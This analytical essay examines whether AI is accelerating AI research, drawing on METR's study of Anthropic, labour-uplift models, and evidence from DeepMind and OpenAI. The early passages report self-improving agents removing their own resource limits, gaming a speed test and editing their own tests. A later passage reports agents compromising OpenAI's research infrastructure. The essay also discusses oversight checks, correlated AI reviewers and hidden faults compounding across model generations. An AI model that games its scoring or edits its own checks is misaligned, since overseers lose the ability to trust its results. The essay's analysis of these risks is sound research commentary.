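These results don't show that careful checking is wasteful in general. The accuracy differences were often only a task or two, and the study ran the command-line tasks in only one order. More importantly, the agents had few tasks on which an improvement could make up for the resources it took. In the repository series, they lost everything they had learned after every 15 tasks. A developer whose model serves millions of people could benefit from a good test across far more work. But in a software loop on a fixed stock of chips, checking still uses computing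 time that could go to other work.

Spending more doesn't help if the test rewards the wrong thing, because a system that searches for high scores will also find ways to get them without doing the work. For example, when Zelikman and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer, they first wrote the resource limits into the improver's prompt. The improver could rewrite that prompt, and in later rounds it removed the limits and tried to exploit the scoring. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which was outside the code the improver was rewriting.

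Hidden tests seem to help, though they don't solve the problem. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents from different stages of the AIDE² run to write faster code for graphics chips, and scored that code on a speed test that ran it in isolation. They then put the code into real training programs to check whether the speedup remained. By this measure, the starting agent gamed the speed test in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%, even though AIDE² had never selected for honesty on such tasks. The production agent gamed it in 39%, about three cases more than the final agent, so the difference between those two means little.

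During the same run, AIDE² also changed one of its own tests. A scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and one of the rewrites fixed this fault. Srikanth and colleagues present the fix as a sign that the system repaired a broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. However, a system that can repair its test can probably also weaken it, and either change could raise its score.

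## What AI companies and outside investigators have observed

Outsiders can study self-rewriting agents because many of them are small and public, but the largest feedback loop runs inside the AI companies, where staff use unreleased models to help build the next ones. In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study of that loop so far, which examined Anthropic.

### METR's study of Anthropic

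The study ran for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team had scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try those models.

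Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where someone has defined the problem and can grade the answer. The public evidence comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
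|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise the team |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old pace, so it made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year. The 95% interval makes this result look more precise than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Much of the wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

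METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

A lasting change of pace can also be hard to tell from a single jump. If scores had been rising by 10 points a year, one unusually good model could raise them by 20 in a year, and the next year's gain might be only 10 again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no clear change in pace otherwise. The unreleased models fit that explanation much less well, because they continued the faster trend. METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so the analysis includes progress that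 outsiders couldn't yet see.

Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. If its normal pace was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the increase was about 1.6-fold instead of 1.9-fold. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturated, so fewer of their questions can distinguish one strong model from another.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

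METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this share very uncertain. If the pace doubled, for example, that share would mean AI had raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on a share. EconoTimes points out in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) that the published report contains no decisive evidence about the cause.

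In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they could try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR thinks that causes other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

AI could contribute this much without working alone. METR found that AI still couldn't make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic similarly judged in September that its model was "not close" to substituting for its researchers.

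Nobody has measured how Anthropic would have done over a year without AI, so the 80% has to be a judgement. It seems reasonable, given how much AI use grew over the same months, but I would trust the measured acceleration more than the estimate of how much each cause contributed.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR writes that it could share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

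Anthropic said it redacted this information because sharing it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

The redacted evidence wasn't conclusive even to those who saw it. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine them. The full report might make the much stronger case that people commonly assume it would, but it might also show more clearly why the team disagreed.

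*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, the compute and data problems discussed earlier may not limit progress soon. This finding is especially hard to assess because readers can't see which bottlenecks METR considered or how close any of them were. A shortage of chips for experiments might also become obvious only after AI had produced many more ideas to test.

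Two other facts affect how far to trust the study. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR disclosed both facts and acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

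### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the researchers' speed, because their work is only part of what progress requires. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the size of that speedup. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted version.

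The calculation assumes that if the index rises twice as fast, effective compute is growing twice as fast. This is true if each index point always requires the same percentage increase in effective compute, which roughly holds for past models but may not for newer ones.

If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, effective compute grew ninefold a year. At double that pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year. If training compute still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years of its former progress in one year. If efficiency had supplied two thirds of the earlier growth, its pace would have to rise only 2.5-fold. Cotra therefore estimates that algorithmic progress sped up by a factor of 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. The calculation assumes that training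 compute kept growing at its old rate and that better algorithms accounted for the rest of the growth.

Improving algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of 1. The pace of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast would take 4 to 9 times the labour.

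This is the least secure step. In the CES formula from the discussion of compute bottlenecks, with equal weights and $\rho = -0.5$, doubling the pace takes about 6 times the labour and tripling it takes about 42 times. With $\rho = -1$, no amount of labour could triple it. The inferred uplift also depends heavily on the starting figure for the overall speed-up. The table uses Cotra's square-root rule, assumes that compute and algorithms contributed equally to past progress, and gives AI credit for the whole acceleration.

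| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3x to 3x, so the same study is compatible with a labour uplift of about 3x to 25x.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy gains sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates that the uplift may now need to be about 10, assuming that Anthropic couldn't offset the growing difficulty by hiring or adding compute faster than before.

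By rough arithmetic, this requirement grows quickly. Suppose research effort used to triple every year, as in the earlier calibration, and that this was just enough for a steady pace. Keeping algorithmic progress at twice that pace requires effort to grow ninefold a year. Growth in staff and compute still triples effort each year, so AI has to triple it again. If labour counts for half of research effort, the labour uplift has to grow ninefold over the year. Starting from 4, it would need to reach about 10 after five months, 12 after six and 36 after a full year.

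Cotra's estimate of 10 is therefore plausible if AI became the main cause fairly recently and algorithmic progress only doubled. If progress tripled, the uplift would have to rise from 9 to 81 within six months. Staff report an average uplift of about 12, but only in informal polls. A simpler explanation for part of the acceleration is that some gains were unusually easy, for example because reinforcement learning had opened up many new improvements.

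An uplift of 10 in this sense means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day. This would be worth more to Anthropic than having ten times the staff, because people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have had the same effect.

### What eightfold code output implies

Anthropic's code figures provide a partly independent estimate. The amount of code each engineer merged was constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

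In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa (2026) works out what the figure would imply for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helps only with code. In a Cobb-Douglas model, the uplift to a researcher's total output is the code multiple raised to the power of coding's share of time:

$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of time spent coding, not the difficulty of finding ideas as in Jones's equation.

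The result barely changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other.

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If other work is a bottleneck, researchers shift their time to it, so only an enormous coding speed-up could explain eight times as much code. If code can replace other work, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up could explain the increase. These effects nearly cancel when output rises by a factor of about $e^2$, or 7.4, which happens to be close to eight.

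The estimate depends more on whether the new code is as valuable as the old. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, the real increase in output is only 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code, that increase implies an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching a long agent run, and some of it is barely useful.

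Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Output per person then rose to 5.8 times the old level, and later to 8 times. Kwa's central estimate for AI coding help alone is a factor of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. AI help with other work would raise the total.

These figures fit poorly with a labour uplift of 10. In the Cobb-Douglas model, an uplift of 10 with eight times as much code would require researchers to do about 12 times as much other work. Even if code output had doubled again by October, other work would still have to increase about sixfold. That is hard to believe, because METR found that AI was weak at working autonomously on the most important parts of training. With eight times as much code, an uplift of 4 would require only twice as much other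 work. The lower end of Cotra's range therefore seems more likely, which would mean that AI caused less of the acceleration or that experiments mattered less than the model assumes.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The difference between a speed-up of 1.8 and one of 2 matters more because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, meeting the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

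Anthropic's public statements have moved quickly towards this threshold. In April 2026 it described the acceleration as "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI. In its August risk report, it put the effect at less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

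METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, and finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its IPO filing in November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's study as showing that the company has already met it.

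That seems likely but not certain. METR compared the new pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate. If Anthropic had progressed faster at some earlier time, doubling its recent pace wouldn't be enough. The policy also doesn't make fully clear whether AI must cause the whole doubling or only most of it.

Outside review of these judgements has proved useful before. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also neglected the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had since shown that the model couldn't automate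 research in key fields.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

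People still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. This figure measures something different from Anthropic's report that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code. If an engineer tells a model what to build, lets it write every line and then reviews the result, the change counts as both AI-written and human-steered. The two companies may therefore be working in fairly similar ways.

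AI could also speed up engineers considerably while people still steer 88% of changes. If the other 12% took no time and the rest took as long as before, engineers would finish only about 14% faster. But if AI also halved the time for the human-steered changes, they would finish more than twice as fast. The steady capability index is therefore better evidence against an acceleration than the share of changes that involve people.

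About a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement with much of the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term in its broad sense, as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. His claim doesn't contradict the October report, because AI could have become a major contributor while problems got harder, leaving the overall pace about the same. Faster releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, since four models that each gain three points bring no more progress than two that each gain six.

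If both companies' measurements are right, heavy use of AI does not automatically double a company's pace. Anthropic may have had better models for research, or used them better. Google DeepMind may also have had less to gain if it started with more staff and more effective tools. The difference could also come partly from measurement, because the companies' indices probably include different benchmarks and nobody outside Google DeepMind has examined it as METR examined Anthropic.

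OpenAI's evidence is mostly about use. The share of its research compute that goes to internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months, but it must have started at 1% or less. The rise shows that OpenAI's researchers came to use agents far more, and presumably found them worth the compute. It doesn't show how much faster the research went, and someone who starts running a hundred agents will usually give the later ones less valuable work.

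OpenAI has also applied a "High" rating for self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model at this level helps every researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, "Critical", includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling falls between the two. Because the High rating is based on help to individual researchers, OpenAI could give it even if compute shortages kept overall progress from speeding up much.

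### Whether the loop could sustain itself

Anthropic's training compute was growing throughout METR's study, so its acceleration doesn't show what would happen on a fixed stock of chips.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better models add research labour, this labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. Davidson raised the estimated strength of the first link the most, because a moderate rise in the capability index seems to have brought a large increase in useful labour. The third link may also be a little stronger than expected. If part of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, the same effort produced more than before.

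The evidence on the second link is more limited. Davidson argues that roughly doubling the pace through extra labour rules out the strongest views about compute bottlenecks. A twofold limit on the speedup in algorithmic progress would indeed be hard to reconcile with Cotra's estimate that algorithms are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. But that estimate is consistent with a sixfold limit, which progress could reach within a year or two if AI labour keeps growing. Growing compute may also have hidden part of the bottleneck, because larger training runs let new algorithms deliver their full benefit.

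Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI research will be automated soon, but only somewhat more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. That difference seems right, because METR's study is fairly direct evidence that AI has become useful for research but only indirect evidence about what AI could do without more chips.

### Compute, benchmark tuning and commercial interest

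METR is confident that faster growth in *training compute* didn't cause the acceleration. This removes the most obvious alternative explanation and is one of the stronger parts of the study, since the team saw Anthropic's internal figures. But compute for experiments is a separate input. If Anthropic had moved chips from other uses to experiments, its algorithms could have improved faster without changing the size of its training runs. The public evidence is not enough to determine how much this contributed.

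Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. A developer that trains its models on tasks similar to the tests will get higher scores without an equal gain in general usefulness. The same amount of tuning for every model would raise all the scores without making them rise faster, so tuning would have to increase over time to look like acceleration. That is possible, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. The progress on well-specified tasks would be real, as METR claims, but the scores could overstate progress on open-ended research.

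METR's tests of public models provide some independent support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. This makes the improvement harder to gauge, because existing tests are increasingly unable to rank the strongest models reliably.

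Anthropic has commercial reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its models are improving at an accelerating rate, but admitting that it had crossed its own safety threshold could bring new obligations and attract regulators. A share filing also has to warn investors about risks, so saying the company "may imminently meet" a threshold is partly legal caution. In August, Anthropic's public wording was more modest than its private estimate, which would be surprising if it were simply exaggerating its progress. The bigger problem is that Anthropic chose what the public could see, so outsiders can't check for bias in either direction.

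### Public discoveries

Discoveries outside the companies provide evidence that doesn't depend on redacted data. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Anyone can check a published proof or a confirmed software flaw, and a model can't make a new discovery by training on the answer, which can inflate benchmark scores.

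Discovery counts can also mislead. The number of software flaws found can double because twice as many people are looking, or because a new tool makes minor flaws easy to report. One major algorithm may matter more than a hundred small ones. Computers can check answers in cybersecurity and much of mathematics, so a rise in discoveries there might reflect the narrow acceleration described earlier and be weak evidence about research that needs judgement.

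Records of algorithms are the most relevant to self-improvement, and probably the least complete. AI companies keep their best training methods secret for the same reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. If Anthropic's algorithms had started improving three times as fast in late 2025, the public record might show very little of it, at least until other developers found the same methods or employees took them elsewhere. A steady rate of public discovery would therefore be only weak evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic. It would be stronger evidence against the idea that today's public models speed up research wherever people use them.

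## Human work and many AI copies inside one developer

AI companies have sped up while people still make many of the decisions, but the work left to people limits how much faster they could go. By Amdahl's law, if people do a fraction $h$ of the work at their old speed, the whole project goes at most $1/h$ times as fast, however fast AI does the rest. The maximum speedup is 10 times if people do 10% of the work and 100 times if they do 1%.

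Automating the last tasks therefore speeds up a project far more than automating the early ones. In a project that used to take 100 days, automating the first 50 days of work doubles the speed, and so does automating one of the last two days that still need human work.

### Why the share of tasks matters more than genius

Amdahl's law assumes that the remaining human tasks never get faster. A company could speed some of them up by adding the people whose old tasks AI has taken over. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, allows for this. (The equation for ideas comes from a different economist, Charles Jones.) In his model, a fixed research budget pays for people and machines, which do different tasks, and a parameter $\theta$ sets how strongly slow tasks hold back the whole. At $\theta = -1$, progress depends on the harmonic mean of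 the output on each task, an average that the smallest values dominate. If a third of the budget goes to machines today, even infinitely productive machines can raise the pace by at most

$$\left(\frac{3}{2\rho}\right)^2$$

where $\rho$ is the share of today's human tasks that people keep. The table compares this with Amdahl's law, assuming for the latter that human tasks take up all the time at present.

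| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Limit under Amdahl's law | Limit in Benjamin Jones's model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 225 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 22,500 times |

When people keep a tenth of their tasks, they have a tenth as many to do and each gets ten times as much labour, which together gives a factor of 100. The other factor of 2.25 comes from the tasks that machines already do, which no longer cost anything or cause delays. This estimate seems too optimistic for work such as setting a research direction, since ten research directors don't decide ten times as fast as one. For that kind of work, the limit under Amdahl's law is probably more accurate.

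In this model, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the research tasks people do now, however good it is at them. If it takes over 60%, machines must also become about 100 times as productive at their tasks, but if it takes over 80%, about ten times is enough. These figures assume that people now do half of all research tasks.

The results depend heavily on $\theta$. Jones cites estimates of $\theta$ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median of about -1, but they come from differences among people on research teams and may not apply to machines. He points out that a computer does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up to match. He expects much larger gains in fields such as software design, where nearly all the work is mental. AI research resembles those fields, except that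 it needs experiments. The model treats an AI's ability and the share of tasks it can do as separate, but a smarter AI can usually take over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share of the work might shrink, using the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. Each time the time horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do. If people still did 10% of the work, two doublings would leave them with 1.6%, which would take less than nine months at the recent pace. On this estimate, human tasks wouldn't limit the loop for long. But the estimate assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length. A researcher may need only an hour to choose a problem, and be right for reasons that a model can't reproduce.

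### What people still do

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs. High-level planning was a minimal part of their output. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

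Choosing problems is the clearest example of work that AI doesn't yet do well, and judging ambiguous results is another. Anthropic thinks people are still better at knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. In its test of research judgement, a Claude judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen a good next step.

People also decide who gets compute, partly for reasons unrelated to ability. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that company leaders will always decide which projects get resources and are unlikely to let AI run experiments on billions of dollars' worth of compute without human involvement. He considers this a small but permanent source of friction.

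Finally, people approve changes. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, and staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. An automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change. Anthropic ran it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful, but it would have missed the other two thirds.

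Nobody has published a figure for $h$. Google DeepMind reports that people steer or contribute to 88% of code changes, but this counts changes, not hours. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work and argues that AI progress would still accelerate in a compounding way even if Claude never learned to set direction. This seems right only up to a limit. If people kept 5% of the work, the company could work at most 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous speedup, but the gains would stop compounding as the company approached it, unless people got faster at the remaining 5% or handed some of it to AI.

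### Oversight as a chosen brake

Some of this work would stay with people even if AI did it equally well. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and a better planning model wouldn't by itself be a reason to change that. Many jobs both make up for AI's weaknesses and support human oversight. For example, an engineer who reviews Claude's code can correct its mistakes and keep track of what is changing.

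Oversight takes up a larger share of development time as everything else speeds up. Suppose a company takes 30 days to build a new version of a model and three days to check it. Skipping the check would make each round 10% faster. If AI cuts the building time to one day, skipping the same check would make each round four times as fast. The company then has a much stronger reason to drop the check, even though it is as useful as before.

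A fault that gets through can also affect every later version. Anthropic warns that the rare misaligned behaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. In a simple example with invented numbers, if each new model has a 2% chance of acquiring a hidden fault that all its successors inherit, the chance of at least one such fault after 20 generations is about 33%. A check that catches four out of five faults lowers it to about 8%. A faster loop reaches the twentieth generation sooner, which leaves less time for a fault to show up in use.

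OpenAI slowed its own development in this way in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%.

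Total use of chips for this training hardly changed, however, because researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction slowed work on the model that caused concern without leaving much hardware idle. Such restrictions are therefore less of a burden on a company than they may appear, though experiments on a weaker model may be less valuable. Restricting one model also does little to slow a company's research as a whole.

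Companies could try to speed up the checks instead of dropping them. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the advances that speed up AI development should also improve monitoring and control. They probably will to some extent, but AI reviewers are less independent than they look. If two independent reviewers each miss 20% of faults, only 4% get past both, but if the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses nearly all the same faults, the figure is close to 20%.

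### A million copies are not a million minds

Copies also have much the same ideas. Suppose 100 copies each pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random. They will try only about 63 different ideas, because some will pick the same one. If 80% of their picks fall on the same 20 ideas, they will try only about 37. A shared list would prevent this, but the copies would have to spend time coordinating. They also have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

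Economists represent these losses with the exponent $\lambda$ in the equation for ideas, sometimes called the parallelization penalty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets it at 3/4. Ten times as many researchers then make progress

$$10^{0.75} \approx 5.6$$

times as fast. If a company with 1,000 researchers added copies that could do the work of a million more, its labour would rise about 1,000-fold but its pace only about 178-fold. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the pace would rise about 32-fold. These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the limits from compute. The right value of $\lambda$ for AI is unknown. Copies may duplicate more than people do because they think alike, or less because they can read each other's complete records.

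Experiments show strongly diminishing returns from adding more agents. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working independently achieved 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved. Teams that shared their work kept improving for longer. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the score by 1.27% in teams and by 0.64% when agents worked independently. Groups of 100 agents did best when divided into several teams of moderate size.

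The same experiments are also evidence that quantity can replace quality. Teams of ten copies of a fairly small open model overtook GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, at equal cost. This goes against Tadepalli's example of the students who could never match Alec Radford. But the agents' tasks were scored, so it was easy to pick the best of many attempts. In open-ended research, someone has to recognize the best attempt, and more attempts make that harder.

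*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that parallel work helped least on the task closest to AI research. Running four agents instead of one raised the best score by 21% on one optimization problem but didn't raise it on a task to improve the training of a language model. Progress levelled off even when agents could communicate. Teams did better when they periodically discarded their working history, which suggests that agents get stuck on their own earlier ideas as well as on each other's.

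Dividing the work helps too. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) gave agents specialized research roles and let them share their experience. On programs for graphics chips, their code had 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than code from agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than code from agents that shared experience without roles. So some of the penalty comes from poor organization, which AI companies can improve.

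Parallel work can save time even when some of it is duplicated. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached good results sooner than one laboratory did. But they wrote 120 papers to reach 79.8% accuracy, while the single laboratory reached 78.2% with 40. *Failing to Explore* (2026) proves that, on certain search tasks, splitting a fixed budget among parallel threads never beats the best possible single thread, because one thread could make all the same attempts and use the result of each to choose the next. Real models fall short of the best possible thread, so parallel work may still help them.

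### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert uses the limits on people and AI copies to argue against a fast takeoff. He accepts that AI is already improving AI, but calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because friction uses up more and more of the gains. An intelligence explosion would need a closed loop in which each model brings a bigger improvement than the last and losses don't grow. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

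One source of loss is that automated research works best on a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model that does better on its training measure may be no more useful to people, and improving it on one task can make it worse at others. The other main source is the shortage of good tasks for agents. A researcher who goes from one agent to three or four gains a lot. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts many could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day, and he expects AI managers to have the same problem.

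A process can keep compounding despite losses. If each round would have made AI 1.5 times as capable and friction uses up 30% of the gain, each round still makes it 1.35 times as capable. After ten rounds, AI would be about 20 times as capable, instead of 58 times. Growth becomes linear only if the losses keep growing relative to the gains. Lambert gives plausible reasons to expect that adding agents will cause this, but doesn't measure how quickly it happens. A company might also reorganize its research so that fewer steps need a person. Technologik compares this to Indian drug makers, which got around Western methods by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture, but adds that it took them years.

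Faster workers avoid part of the parallelization penalty. Ten copies at normal speed may try the same idea on the same day, while one worker at ten times the speed can try ten ideas in a row and learn from each. The single worker also doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. Economists' estimates of $\lambda$ mostly reflect hiring more people, so they may understate what faster AI could do.

Estimates differ widely on how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of overall AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times as fast. It also reports that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, appears to imply about eight times. Anthropic's estimate in April 2026 implied about 40 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, making them ten times as fast would speed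 up progress by a factor of about 2.7, 2.2 or 1.5, respectively.

Much of the disagreement is probably about how long fast workers would have to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose a researcher spends four hours planning an experiment that then runs for 20 hours. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the cycle from 24 hours to 20.4, a speed-up of only 18%. A smarter researcher could gain more by choosing an experiment that settles the question in one run instead of five. There is slight evidence that extra thinking can somewhat improve such choices, since it made Claude Opus 5.0 statistically indistinguishable from the newer Opus 5.5 on *TasteVal*, though at a 42% higher total cost.

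## Rival developers and the wider economy

How far a developer can pull ahead depends on how much its rivals can copy. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast rise in one AI's capability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition, in which "fast" means weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and the AI ends up far smarter than anything else around.

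### Many contributors or one system

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that secretly improves a set of tools and uses them to build better ones until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, but bursts of this mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By Hanson's count, at most three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

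The closest real case to recursive self-improvement that Hanson knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team was skilled and years ahead of everyone else, but its tools didn't make it radically more productive, even at improving the tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

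He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor beats the others. The gap is larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when one win brings the resources for the next. It is smaller when information leaks and when competitors share standards that help them use it, or when firms buy inputs from each other, because some of the winner's gains then go to its suppliers.

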